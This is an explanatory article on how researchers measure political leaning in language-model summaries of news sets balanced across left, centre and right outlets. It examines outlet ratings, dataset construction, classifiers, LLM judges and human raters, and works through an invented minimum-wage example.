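# Measuring the political leaning of language-model outputs on balanced news input

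## What is being measured and how a test runs

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and generates more text. When the text concerns politics, the output can favour one side, and researchers have several ways of measuring how often it does and in which direction. One method starts from balanced input, a set of articles on one event with equal numbers from outlets rated left, centre and right. In the simplest case, a model writes a single summary of three articles, one from each kind of outlet, and researchers check whether the summary leans left or right.

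Many people now encounter news in AI-generated summaries. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports a survey of nine countries in which 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine during the previous week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news. Deliberate use is less common. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Of those users, 35% gave compiling stories from different outlets as a reason, which is nearly the same task as the one in the test. Web browsers also have summary buttons. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, point out that such tools give readers little reason to open the original article, and so little chance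 of noticing a distortion.

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) compared thirteen open-weight models using FairNews, a dataset they built of 742 articles on 181 events. For one part of the study, they used only balanced input sets and expected an unbiased model's summaries to be about 0.33 left, 0.33 centre and 0.33 right. That expectation already contains most of the difficulties with this kind of measurement.

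### Left, centre and right

In United States media ratings, "left" and "right" each refer to a set of policy views. Stony Brook University Libraries associate left-leaning outlets with social justice, progressive policies and government intervention in the economy, and right-leaning outlets with traditional values, limited government and free markets. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Left vs. Right Bias* warns that its list of positions takes an American perspective and may not fit other countries.

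AllSides, the company whose ratings FairNews uses, assigns outlets to five classes. It combines reviews by editors from different political camps with blind surveys, in which participants rate content without knowing who published it. Each outlet gets a score from −6 to +6. Scores of −3 and below are Left, scores from there to −1 are Lean Left, and scores between −0.99 and +0.99 are Center. The same cutoffs on the positive side define Lean Right and Right. Huang and colleagues merged the two "lean" classes into left and right, which leaves three classes.

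An outlet rating applies to a whole publisher, and every article inherits it, even a routine report of a court date in a partisan paper. An article label describes one article based on its own text. The two can disagree, and a test that mixes them up will produce errors that are hard to spot afterwards.

### Summaries, classifiers and two kinds of slant

Researchers call the model's task multi-document summarisation. Rajan and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Political Discourse using multi-source News Summarization*, define it as the automatic extraction of information from several texts on the same topic, and say that an ideal system organises the material to represent diverse views. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *NeuS*, aimed instead for a neutral summary that keeps the important information and carries as little slant as possible. Their standard was the short roundups that AllSides'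 writers produce to accompany a left, a centre and a right article on one event, and they collected 3,564 such trios. Both aims are reasonable ideas of fairness, but a summary that presents the views of both camps will differ from one that removes the slant.

To find out which way a summary leans, the researcher needs a text classifier, a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list. The usual kind is trained on labelled examples. It gives every label a score, with the scores adding up to one, and picks the label with the highest score. Huang and colleagues used a version of BERT further trained on political ideology. BERT is a small language model that researchers often adapt for such work. Xia and colleagues instead used an LLM judge, a large language model given written instructions for labelling another model's text.

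A text can lean through selection, meaning which facts and voices it includes, or through framing, meaning how it words and emphasises them. Lee and colleagues treat both as framing bias, calling them informational and lexical, and illustrate them with real headlines. Headlines about the Trump administration holding back military aid to Ukraine differed in selection. The one from the right added that the administration cited corruption concerns, while those from the left and centre linked the hold to the coming call with Ukraine's president. Headlines about a fatal shooting in Portland differed mostly in framing, with a "suspect" and a "protester" in the one from the left and a "gunman" and a "victim" in the one from the right.

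A classifier's label does not show whether a summary leans because of the views it includes or the words it uses. A summary may be labeled "right" because it includes three conservative voices and one liberal, or because it includes two of each and describes them in conservative vocabulary. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own measures, which count proportions and coverage and so cannot assess loaded words that don't change those numbers.

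### One test from start to finish

The test has six steps: input, generation, classification, validation, baseline and interpretation. This section illustrates them with an invented event in which the governor of a US state signs a law raising the minimum wage from $12 to $17 an hour over three years.

The researcher picks three articles of similar length as input. The left outlet's article opens with a home-care worker and quotes a union leader on a "long-overdue raise". The centre outlet's article gives the vote, the timetable and a quotation from each side. The right outlet's article opens with a restaurant owner who expects to lay off two cooks, and refers throughout to a "wage mandate".

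Next, the researcher puts the three texts into a prompt in random order and asks the model for a summary. The basic prompt in FairNews is a request for "a comprehensive summary that combines information" from the documents. It does not mention balance or neutrality, so any leaning in the result does not come from an instruction about either. Suppose the model returns six sentences. Two state facts, the signing and the date of the first increase. Two report what the union leader and the home-care worker said, and two report what the restaurant owner and a business group that predicts job losses said.

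The researcher can run the classifier on single sentences or on the whole summary. Huang and colleagues do both, for different measures. If the classifier makes no mistakes, it labels one third of the sentences in this summary left, one third centre and one third right. The whole summary gets one label, presumably centre. Because one summary is little evidence about a model, the researcher repeats the procedure over many events and adds up the results. The leaning proportions are the shares of generated text in each class.

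Classifiers make mistakes, so researchers need to validate them before trusting the totals. People who know US politics label a sample of the same summaries without seeing the classifier's answers. The researcher then compares the two sets of labels in a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the classifier gives each label to texts of each true class. If the readers label fifty summaries "centre" and the classifier labels thirty of those "right", a surplus of "right" labels in the totals may come entirely from the classifier's errors. Huang and colleagues chose classifiers with a published record and list human validation as one way to improve their study.

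The researcher then needs a baseline to compare the proportions with. FairNews uses the uniform baseline, which is one third of each label. The main alternative is the source baseline, which comes from running the same classifier on the source articles. The two could easily differ in the wage example. If the right-leaning outlet had published a plain agency-style report on the signing, the classifier might label one article left and two centre, and there would be no reason to expect a faithful summary to contain one third right.

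The last step is interpretation, where most overstatement happens. A skew is a departure from the chosen baseline. The model may have caused it by dropping one side's voices or adopting the other side's words, but it can also come from slanted input articles, classifier error, too few events, or a baseline that no sensible summary would meet. Huang and colleagues report that centre falls short of one third in all thirteen models, but each of these explanations needs checking before anyone concludes that the models are polarised.

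### Three meanings of "centre"

"Left" and "right" are contestable but at least point in a direction. "Centre" is worse, because people who run these tests use it for three different properties:

- Outlet centre: the text comes from a publisher rated centre.
- Balance centre: the text gives left and right views roughly equal room.
- No-signal centre: the text contains nothing political to go on, like the sentence about when the first wage increase takes effect.

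AllSides can give the same Center rating to an outlet that shows little bias and one that publishes a balance of left and right articles. Ad Fontes Media's *What Does it Mean if a Source has a 'Middle/Balanced' Bias?* similarly includes in its middle category both sites with hardly any bias and sites whose content varies in its bias. AllSides' *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019) warns that a Center outlet may still run slanted articles and may leave out legitimate views from either side.

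The audit by Xia and colleagues shows how much an outlet's rating can differ from the leaning of its articles. They sampled 1,000 articles from each of fifteen US outlets, five left, five centre and five right, and obtained browser summaries for 13,777 of them. The browsers summarised one article at a time, so this was not a multi-document test. An LLM judge labelled each article by its framing, tone and evaluative language. It labelled 8,381 articles (61%) neutral, 2,919 left-leaning and 2,477 right-leaning, whereas only about a third would have been neutral if every article had matched its outlet's rating. Since the centre outlets supplied at most 5,000 articles, at least 3,381 of the neutral ones came from outlets rated left or right. The judge may have labelled articles neutral too readily, but a good deal of what partisan outlets publish is ordinary reporting. A set of three articles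 can therefore be balanced by outlet even when two or all three of them carry no political signal.

The same ambiguity affects the output. Here are three summaries that a model might write of the wage story, each six sentences long, with the labels that an error-free classifier would plausibly assign:

| Invented summary | Sentences left / centre / right | Label for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
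| Two sentences for each side, two of plain fact | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | centre |
| One for the union, three for employers, two of plain fact | 0.17 / 0.33 / 0.50 | right |
| Plain fact only | 0 / 1 / 0 | centre |

Most editors would object only to the summary with three sentences favouring employers. The plain-fact summary also fails against the uniform baseline, and the even-handed one passes only if the researcher counts sentences. If the researcher counts whole texts, a model that wrote an even-handed summary of each of a hundred events would get a hundred centre labels. Its proportions of left, centre and right would be 0, 1 and 0, as far from one third each as those of a model whose summaries were all labelled left or all labelled right.

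Using the classifier's scores instead of its final label does not remove the problem. Huang and colleagues do this for one of their measures, treating the three scores for a whole summary as the proportions of left, centre and right in it. But a classifier that recognises an even-handed text as centre will give nearly all of its score to centre. It gives the three classes equal scores when it cannot distinguish between them.

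The examples in *When Bigger Isn't Better* illustrate both ideas of a fair summary. One, about infrastructure, has a sentence on the Democrats' $2 trillion plan, a sentence on the Republicans' $800 billion alternative and a sentence on what the parties agree on. If the classifier labels these sentences as expected, each label makes up one third of the summary. The other example compresses three articles on a health policy into one sentence, which says roughly that supporters and critics see the changes differently. Huang and colleagues present this summary as fair too, although a single sentence with one label cannot contain equal shares of all three labels.

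## Assembling news input that is balanced

To build balanced input, a researcher needs a left, centre or right label for every article and a way to find articles about the same event. Labelling thousands of articles by hand is slow, so in most datasets of this kind each article's label comes from a rating of its outlet. FairNews, for example, uses AllSides ratings.

### How AllSides rates an outlet

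AllSides has published more than 2,400 ratings, based mainly on its blind surveys and editorial reviews.

For a blind survey, AllSides staff remove the branding from an outlet's headlines and articles. Participants place themselves in one of five political groups, from left to right. AllSides averages the ratings within each group and then across the groups, which should keep a group with more participants from skewing the result. A December 2024 survey had 761 participants and covered five outlets, including the Associated Press and Breitbart. Participants see only a small sample of an outlet's work from one period, and no photographs.

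In an AllSides editorial review, six to nine trained reviewers from the left, centre and right look at an outlet's homepage, headlines, photographs and articles, going back as far as six months. Each reviewer scores the outlet, and AllSides takes a weighted average. The panel can override that average if everyone present agrees on a new score, and at that stage it may consult the outlet's survey results and outside complaints of bias. The editorial review and the survey are therefore not fully independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

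Some outlets have had much less scrutiny. A single reviewer may set an initial rating, which AllSides calls its lowest level of analysis. Readers can vote on whether they agree with a rating, but their votes only prompt a closer look. AllSides also publishes its confidence in each rating, based on how many methods it has used and how well they agree. A researcher can use the confidence level to drop outlets that only one person has assessed.

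AllSides describes its ratings as subjective judgements intended to reflect the average view of Americans. A Center rating means that an outlet does not predictably publish content tilted toward either end of the spectrum, but it does not guarantee that any one article is neutral. AllSides certifies some Center outlets as balanced after a separate audit. A researcher could draw the centre articles only from those outlets, but would have fewer outlets to choose from.

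Ratings also go out of date. In December 2025, AllSides tried a quicker kind of review on The Bulwark, a US political site. Six reviewers each rated 15 headlines and seven full articles, and the outlet's rating moved from Lean Right to Left, with a score of −3.57 (AllSides, 2026). In a three-class scheme, this changes the label of every Bulwark article from right to left. A set that paired a Bulwark article with one from a left-wing outlet would now count as having two left articles and none from the right, even though the text is the same. Researchers should use ratings from about the time the articles appeared and record the date of the ratings.

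### How Huang and colleagues built FairNews

Huang and colleagues started with All the News 2.0, a collection of about 2.7 million articles and essays from 27 American publications, released in 2020. They gave each article its publisher's AllSides rating and used a program to group articles by event. The program could group articles together if they appeared within three days of each other and used similar words.

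The measure of similarity was TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". In its standard form, it gives each word in an article a weight:

weight = (times the word appears in the article) × log(number of articles ÷ number of articles containing the word)

Suppose "wage" and "said" each appear five times in an article. If one article in a hundred contains "wage", the word's weight is 5 × ln 100, or about 23. If nine in ten contain "said", that word's weight is about 0.5. The program then calculates the cosine of the angle between two articles' lists of weights. The result is 1 when the articles use the same weighted words in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common.

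Matching articles by shared words may miss the pairs whose framing differs most. In the invented minimum-wage story, a left article about a "long-overdue raise" and a right article about a "wage mandate" share fewer distinctive words than two lightly edited copies of the same agency report, so a word-matching program will tend to find the copies instead. If the time window spans several days, one side's article may also contain more news simply because it came out later. For example, an article from the day of the signing can't mention a lawsuit that a business group files two days later.

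In *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) grouped articles by embeddings instead of word matching. Embeddings are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A language model then added articles that the first pass had missed and removed ones that did not belong. When three people checked the clusters for one day's news, precision (the share of articles in a cluster that belong there) was 0.941, and recall (the share of relevant articles that the cluster contains) was 0.918. The FairNews team did a lighter check, in which they went through all the clusters looking for events to merge and one author reviewed 30 events for overlap or misalignment.

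Huang and colleagues then removed events that lacked a left, a centre or a right article, and used the publications' section labels to filter out entertainment and sport. They kept only events whose articles totalled fewer than 5,000 words. They merged the five AllSides classes into three because they had too few "lean left" and "lean right" articles to find many events with all five.

The result was 181 events with 742 articles, an average of 4.1 per event. Seventy-five events have exactly three articles, 57 have four, 25 have five and 11 have six. The remaining 13 have between seven and nine.

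Most of this dataset is unbalanced. Huang and colleagues required each event to have articles from all three classes, so an event with three articles must be balanced. Events with six or nine articles may be balanced, but those with four, five, seven or eight cannot be, because those numbers are not divisible by three. The article totals allow at most three events with nine articles. The balanced subset therefore has between 75 and 89 events.

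The true number is probably near the bottom of that range, because larger events have more left articles than smaller ones but about the same number of centre and right articles. The collection may contain more left-rated publishers, or its left-rated publishers may publish more. A researcher can keep these larger events by drawing one article at random from each class. An event with five left, two centre and two right articles has twenty possible sets of three, and running several of them would show how much the result depends on the choice of article.

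### Outlet ratings and article labels

FairNews gives each article its publisher's label, a limitation that Huang and colleagues acknowledge, although they describe the dataset as labelled at the article level. How much this matters depends on how often an article's own leaning differs from its publisher's, and published figures for that are as far apart as 3% and 80%.

The low figure, 3.11%, comes from *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), by Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues. They downloaded 34,737 AllSides articles from 73 outlets on 109 topics, each labeled left, center or right. Only 1,080 of the articles had a label that differed from their outlet's. The dataset also affects the output side of the test, because the classifier in FairNews was trained on it.

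It is doubtful that those labels came from people who judged each article on its text. If they did, outlet ratings would be an excellent substitute for article labels. Baly and colleagues write that AllSides annotates individual articles through blind surveys, editorial reviews and its other methods, but the AllSides methods page they cite describes how it rates outlets and writers. A survey of 761 people that covers five outlets could not produce separate verdicts on tens of thousands of articles. AllSides says in *How Did We Get That Bias Rating?* that it delivers news with "source bias transparency" and often finds interesting articles from sources it has limited information about. This suggests that the label beside an article is usually the outlet's.

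Some evidence points the other way. The Columbia Journalism Review describes AllSides' roundups as collections of articles from different perspectives, "as interpreted and labeled by the team". The 1,080 exceptions may be cases where staff judged the article itself, or where AllSides rates a writer or an opinion section separately from the rest of the outlet. Either way, 3.11% is best read as how often AllSides departs from its own outlet ratings. Articles could differ from their outlets much more often.

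For *Fair and Balanced?*, Budak, Goel and Rao (2016) recruited 749 online workers who had passed a test of political knowledge to judge 10,502 political articles published in 2013 by fifteen US outlets. Two people read each article, and only one of them could see the outlet's name. They rated how positive or negative the article was toward Democrats and, separately, toward Republicans. Budak and colleagues combined the two ratings into a score from −1 (left) to +1 (right). An article that was very negative about Republicans and neutral about Democrats would score −0.5.

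Their main results use only the readers who could not see the outlet's name. These readers rated about 20% of the *New York Times*'s descriptive news articles left of zero, 10% right of zero and 70% neutral. If every article were labeled left because the *Times* is rated left, about 80% of the labels would differ from the readers' ratings. In Xia and colleagues' browser audit, an LLM judge also found most articles neutral.

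Baly and colleagues argue that crowdsourcing is risky because the public has limited awareness of media bias. Findings from Budak and colleagues partly address this concern, since the two readers of an article agreed 81% of the time and their ratings did not correlate with their stated party affiliation. Readers could also agree because both missed the same subtle slant and marked the article neutral, but in a preliminary analysis the ratings remained reliable even among articles rated as leaning.

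The more serious problem is that the question was about parties, and, as Budak and colleagues point out, an article can argue for a liberal or conservative position without favouring a party. The left article in the wage story, with its home-care worker and its union leader, might never mention the Democrats, and readers could fairly call it neutral toward both parties. So the 70% probably overstates how much of the *Times* lacks any leaning. The two studies also define the middle category differently. Baly and colleagues use "center" for articles biased towards a centrist ideology and exclude those that lack political bias, while Budak and colleagues' neutral articles may have no political leaning.

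Haider and colleagues used a broader definition of leaning. They asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o how closely each article aligned with the viewpoints, policies or concerns of either party, without telling it the publisher. Their dataset covers more than 140,000 articles from ten publishers in 2024. The *New York Times* leaned left on the environment but was close to neutral on technology, a difference that a single rating for the outlet would hide. On a test set of 50 articles, the model's scores correlated at 0.80 on average with those of three doctoral students, whose scores correlated at 0.76 on average with one another.

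Huang and colleagues defend publisher ratings as the most scalable option, which is a good argument for a training set of 35,000 articles but a much weaker one for a test with 75 events of three articles each. Having three people read each of those 225 articles would take 22.5 hours in total at two minutes per reading, roughly the median in Budak and colleagues' study. Researchers who do this can still select articles by outlet, but they will know how many of the "left" and "right" articles actually lean left or right.

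### What equal counts leave unequal

Even with correct labels, three articles can be balanced by count and lopsided in other ways. Suppose the three wage articles had these lengths, and came from outlets with these AllSides scores:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Words | 300 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Share of all words | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Outlet's score (−6 to +6) | −1.2 | 0.0 | +4.5 |

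A model that gives each source space in proportion to its length will write a 200-word summary with 30 words from the left article, 50 from the centre and 120 from the right. If the classifier recognises every sentence's origin, the leaning proportions by word will be 0.15, 0.25 and 0.60. The model will seem to lean heavily to the right, although these proportions only reflect the lengths of the input articles.

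The simplest way to balance length is to choose articles that are already similar in length. Cutting long articles is riskier because news reports usually put the main points first and may leave the other side's reply until later. For example, a right-wing article cut to 300 words might lose its only quotation from a union. If too few events have matching articles, the researcher can let lengths vary, provided the left-wing article is the longest about as often as the right-wing one.

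The 5,000-word limit in FairNews limits the total length of a set but would still allow the set in the table. Huang and colleagues also compared short, medium and long inputs by total length. For most models, factual-consistency scores fell by 0.04 to 0.06 from the shortest inputs to the longest. These scores help assess summary quality, but they don't show whether the longest article in a set took up most of the summary.

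The left outlet in the table also barely qualifies as left, while the right outlet is far to the right. The three scores average +1.1, which AllSides would call Lean Right for a single outlet. Weighting by word count raises the average to +2.5. These averages are crude, since an outlet's score is a poor guide to a single article, but they show that merging five classes into three can hide an imbalance. Pairing left and right outlets at similar distances from zero removes the most obvious mismatches.

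News and opinion need separate treatment. In Budak and colleagues' data, Fox News's descriptive reporting had an average score of 0.03, close to neutral, while its opinion pieces averaged 0.28. A set that pairs a news report from the left with a column from the right is unbalanced whatever the outlet ratings are. AllSides rates news and opinion separately for some outlets, and the researcher should use the rating that applies. But when Haider and colleagues had three people label articles as report, analysis or opinion, agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so it may be safest to leave out borderline articles.

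An event's topic can tilt all three articles about it in the same direction. Budak and colleagues found that both the *New York Times* and Fox News leaned furthest right when covering Democratic scandals and furthest left when covering Republican ones. All three articles in a balanced set about a Democratic senator's indictment may therefore be bad for Democrats. Across the whole test, the researcher needs similar numbers of stories that are awkward for each party. Some events may also have little to do with politics. Huang and colleagues compared political with non-political events, and one of their fairness measures differed by 10–17% between the two for most models.

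Balanced input also leaves out every story that one side ignored. In 2013, Democratic scandals made up almost 10% of Fox News's political articles and Republican scandals 1.5%, while each made up 4% of the *Times*'s. A test that requires coverage from left, centre and right cannot show what a model does with a story that only one side reports, although outlets' selection of news differs most on such stories.

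Randomising the article order is enough, though a researcher with the budget can run all six possible orders of three articles. Huang and colleagues found that which article came first had no significant effect, but another model could behave differently. Outlet and author names are best removed, in case the model responds to them instead of the text. Baly and colleagues did the same when preparing articles for their classifiers. Either all three articles or none should include headlines, since Haider and colleagues found that headlines lean more Republican on average than the articles beneath them.

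The hardest thing to equalise is the number of facts that appear in only one source. Suppose the three wage articles have the same length and all report the vote, the signing and the timetable. The left article spends the rest of its space on one worker's story. The right article adds four points: the planned layoffs, a forecast of job losses, the cost to a typical restaurant and a similar law in a neighbouring state. The centre article adds nothing. A summary that gives each distinct point one sentence will have three sentences of shared facts, one from the left article and four from the right. An editor might well call this a good summary, but if the classifier labels the shared facts centre, its leaning proportions will be about 0.13 left, 0.38 centre and 0.50 right.

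Researchers can at least count such facts before running the model. Haider and colleagues pick out the factual sentences from all the articles on an event and group those with nearly the same meaning. For a set of three articles, this method would show which facts appear in all three and which in only one. Researchers can then discard the most lopsided sets, or keep them and check whether the skew is larger there.

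## Assigning left, centre or right to generated text

Researchers label generated summaries with a trained classifier, an LLM judge or human raters. Each method can label a whole summary or its individual sentences, and these two approaches can give opposite results for the same summary, one left and the other right.

### A classifier trained on news articles

The classifier in FairNews is Bucket Research's *PoliticalBiasBERT* (2023), a free download on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reaches a label in four steps:

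1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adds a marker at the start.
2. BERT represents each token as a list of 768 numbers and updates these lists in twelve rounds. In each round, a token's list changes according to the other tokens in the text, so "right" in "the right to vote" ends up with different numbers from "right" in "the religious right".
3. A final layer takes the list for the opening marker, which by now carries information about the whole text, and calculates three raw scores, one each for left, centre and right.
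4. A function called softmax converts the raw scores into three positive numbers that add up to one.

Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides the result by the total:

confidence in left = e^left ÷ (e^left + e^centre + e^right)

If the raw scores are 2.0 for left, 0.5 for centre and 1.0 for right, raising e to each score gives 7.39, 1.65 and 2.72. Dividing each result by their sum, 11.76, gives confidence scores of 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23. The label is left because it has the highest confidence score.

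The classifier has learned only which patterns of words went with which label in its training texts. It has no separate step for identifying who is speaking or checking whether the text includes the other side's reply.

The model card, the documentation that comes with a shared model, does not identify the texts Bucket Research used for training, or give their number, their length or the classifier's test results. It includes the licence, the language, sample code and the order of the three outputs. It describes the model as BERT trained on "many examples of politically biased texts", lists a paper and code as "coming soon", and cites Baly and colleagues. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, list Baly and colleagues' articles as the training data, which is probably right.

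BERT can take at most 512 tokens at a time, so if the classifier was trained on Baly and colleagues' articles, which average roughly 1,000 words, it processed only part of a typical article. Huang and colleagues capped their summaries at 512 tokens, so whole summaries are about as long as the passages the classifier could have been trained on. Single sentences are much shorter, and nothing in the model card suggests that Bucket Research trained or tested the classifier on them.

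Other researchers start from POLITICS, a version of RoBERTa (itself a successor to BERT) trained further on 3.6 million news articles. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) trained both POLITICS and plain RoBERTa as political classifiers, using Baly and colleagues' articles and some translated German news. On test articles, the POLITICS classifier tended to err toward left and the RoBERTa classifier toward right, even though their classifier training data was the same. Trhlik and Stenetorp averaged the two. Averaging helps with generated text only if the two also err in opposite directions there, but it is still safer than relying on one classifier.

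Volf and Simko wanted a classifier that would also work on unfamiliar kinds of text. They collected twelve datasets of news articles, tweets, podcast descriptions and political statements. They repeatedly trained a model on all but one of the datasets they were using, then tested it on the one left out. Every model did worse on the unfamiliar dataset. They then trained new classifiers on ten datasets combined. One of these, based on POLITICS, is available as "political-leaning-politics".

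This mixture should suit generated text better than news articles alone, but it covers single sentences poorly. Only two of the ten datasets average under 20 words per text. One consists of politicians' tweets and has no centre class. The other has 612 statements, all written by GPT-4, and 29% of them are centre. Volf and Simko balanced the classes by drawing extra centre examples from the datasets that had them, and those datasets are mostly longer news articles. The classifier could therefore have learned that a very short text is probably left or right. Researchers who want to use it on sentences should first test it on some plainly factual ones.

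### An LLM judge

An LLM judge needs no training articles, but its prompt has to define what a classifier learns from examples. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts used to label news with GPT models. The prompts differ in ways that could easily change a result.

One prompt defines centre as news that is neutral or that balances left and right viewpoints, which merges two of the meanings of "centre". Another borrows AllSides' description of a centre publication, including its "balance of articles", which makes little sense for a single text. A longer prompt lists policy positions typical of each side, such as generous government services for the left and lower taxes for the right. A judge given this list might label a summary of the minimum-wage story left because of its topic. A follow-up prompt asks the judge to criticise its first answer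 and says that bias lies in the writing, not the selection of events. The same prompt warns against "highly selected facts", so it is unclear how the judge should treat a summary that leaves out one side's arguments.

The requested form of the answer can affect the label. Wang and colleagues asked for a label with a one-sentence explanation in one run and a three-point explanation in another. Eight of 60 articles got different labels in the two runs.

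The judge never received the outlet's name. In a test on summaries, the name can still reach the judge when a model writes "according to Fox News" or "Breitbart reports", so the researcher should replace such names before the judge sees the text.

Prompts can also include examples. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, with three worked examples and an instruction to use only the text provided and return exactly one label. Nine models wrote short summaries of news articles, some of them under instructions to slant the text. When the instruction was to lean right, the judge labelled 83% of the summaries by xAI's Grok 4 as right, but only 7% of those by Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B. Most summaries that missed their instructed slant got a centre label. The judge can evidently recognise right-leaning text, so much of the difference probably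 comes from the models that wrote the summaries. But how much slant a summary needs to avoid a centre label depends on the judge and its three examples. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the nine models, so it labelled its own summaries as well as the others'.

A judge can also score a text by comparing it with reference texts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives the judge a left-wing and a right-wing text as anchors and uses a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the first anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the second), with 3 meaning balanced between them. With balanced input, the researcher can use the left and right source articles as anchors. But scores are then hard to compare across events, because the same mildly right-leaning summary looks moderate beside a fierce right-wing column and extreme beside a cautious news report.

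The prompt must also specify which kind of leaning to rate. Xia and colleagues had their judge rate each article's ideology on a five-point scale and, separately, its stance toward each party. Of the 4,203 articles that the judge rated negative toward Republicans, at least 1,284 did not count as left-leaning. A test based on stance toward parties would have found much more slant in the same texts.

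Finally, the choice of judge affects the totals. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) repeats an analysis by OpenAI's GPT-4o with four models from other companies. All four agreed with human labels about as well as GPT-4o did, and the main findings held. But the models differed in how widely they spread their scores and in which direction they leaned. These differences are a small problem for a study that compares texts using the same judge, but a serious one for a claim that half of a model's output leans right, because another judge might give a different figure.

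### Human raters

Human raters need the same definitions as an automated judge, because they also differ over how much slant makes a text left or right rather than centre. Wang and colleagues had two trained researchers label 60 news snippets as left, centre or right. Both chose centre more often than the publishers' ratings implied. They rarely confused left with right, and the hardest snippets were mostly factual ones with selective emphasis or suggestive wording. AI summaries often read like that, so raters should agree on how to label some borderline examples before they start. Otherwise, the share of texts labelled centre will partly reflect how much slant the raters tolerate.

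Raters should also work without seeing a machine's label. In the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, 124 online participants labelled articles, saw GPT-4's label and explanation, and then labelled the articles again. Their confidence rose whether or not GPT-4 agreed with the publisher's rating. The odds that they changed their label were about three times higher with detailed explanations than with brief ones.

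Single sentences are hard to rate. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) used statements of 40 to 70 words that readers could understand without the rest of the article, and its annotators still agreed only moderately. Sentences in a summary are often shorter and depend on the sentences around them. "She called it long overdue" could lean left or right, depending on who "she" is and what "it" refers to. A human rater or an LLM judge can read the whole summary with one sentence highlighted, but the FairNews classifier receives each sentence without that context.

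### One summary, three results

Suppose a model writes the following summary of the minimum-wage story, and a classifier labels every sentence correctly:

| | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The governor signed a law on Tuesday raising the minimum wage from $12 to $17 an hour. | centre |
| 2 | The increase will be spread over three years. | centre |
| 3 | The first step takes effect in January. | centre |
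| 4 | A union leader called it a long-overdue raise. | left |
| 5 | A home-care worker said she could now give up her second job. | left |
| 6 | Supporters say that nobody who works full time should live in poverty. | left |
| 7 | A restaurant owner said the "job-killing mandate" would force her to lay off two cooks. | right |
| 8 | A business group condemned the law as government overreach. | right |
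| 9 | The state senate had passed the bill by 31 votes to 18. | centre |
| 10 | The signing took place at a bakery in the state capital. | centre |

The researcher then runs the same classifier on the whole text. Phrases like "job-killing mandate" and "government overreach" may be strong signs of a right-wing article, so suppose the raw scores are 1.0 for left, 0.8 for centre and 1.1 for right. Softmax turns these into 0.34, 0.28 and 0.38. The researcher can now report any of three results:

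| Unit | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for the summary | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of sentences | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Confidence scores as proportions | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The single label classifies the summary as right-leaning, but the summary has more left-leaning sentences than right-leaning ones, and the confidence scores look almost perfectly balanced.

A single label discards the margin between the classifier's scores. If a model wrote a hundred summaries with these same scores, its output would count as 100% right-leaning, although the classifier was close to a three-way tie every time.

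The share of sentences with each label comes closest to measuring how much space each side gets, but it depends on the model's style. "Supporters call the raise overdue, but restaurants expect layoffs" gets one label because it is one sentence. A model that writes shorter sentences would get one left and one right label for the same content. Opening lines such as "Here is a summary of the articles" also need a label.

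A sentence can also lean left or right because of the person it quotes. Huang and colleagues give the example of a summary about the jailing of Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman. They describe it as 11% left, 33% centre and 56% right, which would fit nine sentences split one, three and five. The right-leaning part reports that Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani criticised the judge and suggested that Trump might grant pardons. Giuliani's remarks were a large part of the news that day, so a faithful summary would be hard to write without such sentences.

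The confidence scores are the hardest to defend as proportions. Each score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a label is right for the whole text. A score of 0.33 for left does not mean that a third of the summary is left-leaning, just as a 50% chance of rain does not mean that it will rain for half the day.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the classifier's raw scores for left, centre and right. Raw scores of 0, 0 and 0 give 0.33 for each class, and so do 5, 5 and 5. The same result can therefore come from a text that mixes strong signals from every side, a text with no signals at all, or a text in a style absent from the classifier's training data. If a researcher treats 0.33 for each class as perfect balance, a classifier that can't tell the classes apart will make any model look fair.

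Some classifiers give almost every text a high confidence score. One that Volf and Simko tested, which separates political from non-political texts, gave a score above 0.99 in 90% of cases. If a left, centre and right classifier behaved the same way, its confidence scores would add little information to its labels.

Huang and colleagues do not state which unit they used for their leaning proportions, but their results nearly rule out one label per summary with one summary per event. The smallest centre share among their thirteen models is 0.041. With that unit, the share would be a whole number of summaries divided by the number of balanced events, which is between 75 and 89. No such fraction rounds to 0.041, since the nearest are 3/75, or 0.040, and 4/89, or 0.045. Unless they dropped some events, the proportions must come from sentences, confidence scores or several runs combined.

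Reporting both sentence shares and whole-summary labels takes little extra work, because both use the same summaries and classifier. If the two measures show different leanings, as they do for the wage summary, the researcher has not yet found a skew. Saving the raw scores also lets others check how many labels were near ties.

### Sentences that take no side

Half of the sentences in the wage summary favour neither side, and the one about the bakery is not about politics. A three-class classifier must still label them left, centre or right. The example assumes that it labels them centre, but a real classifier might not. Baly and colleagues left out articles without political bias, so a classifier trained on their data has few, if any, examples of neutral text to learn from. Volf and Simko call the output for non-political text "undefined".

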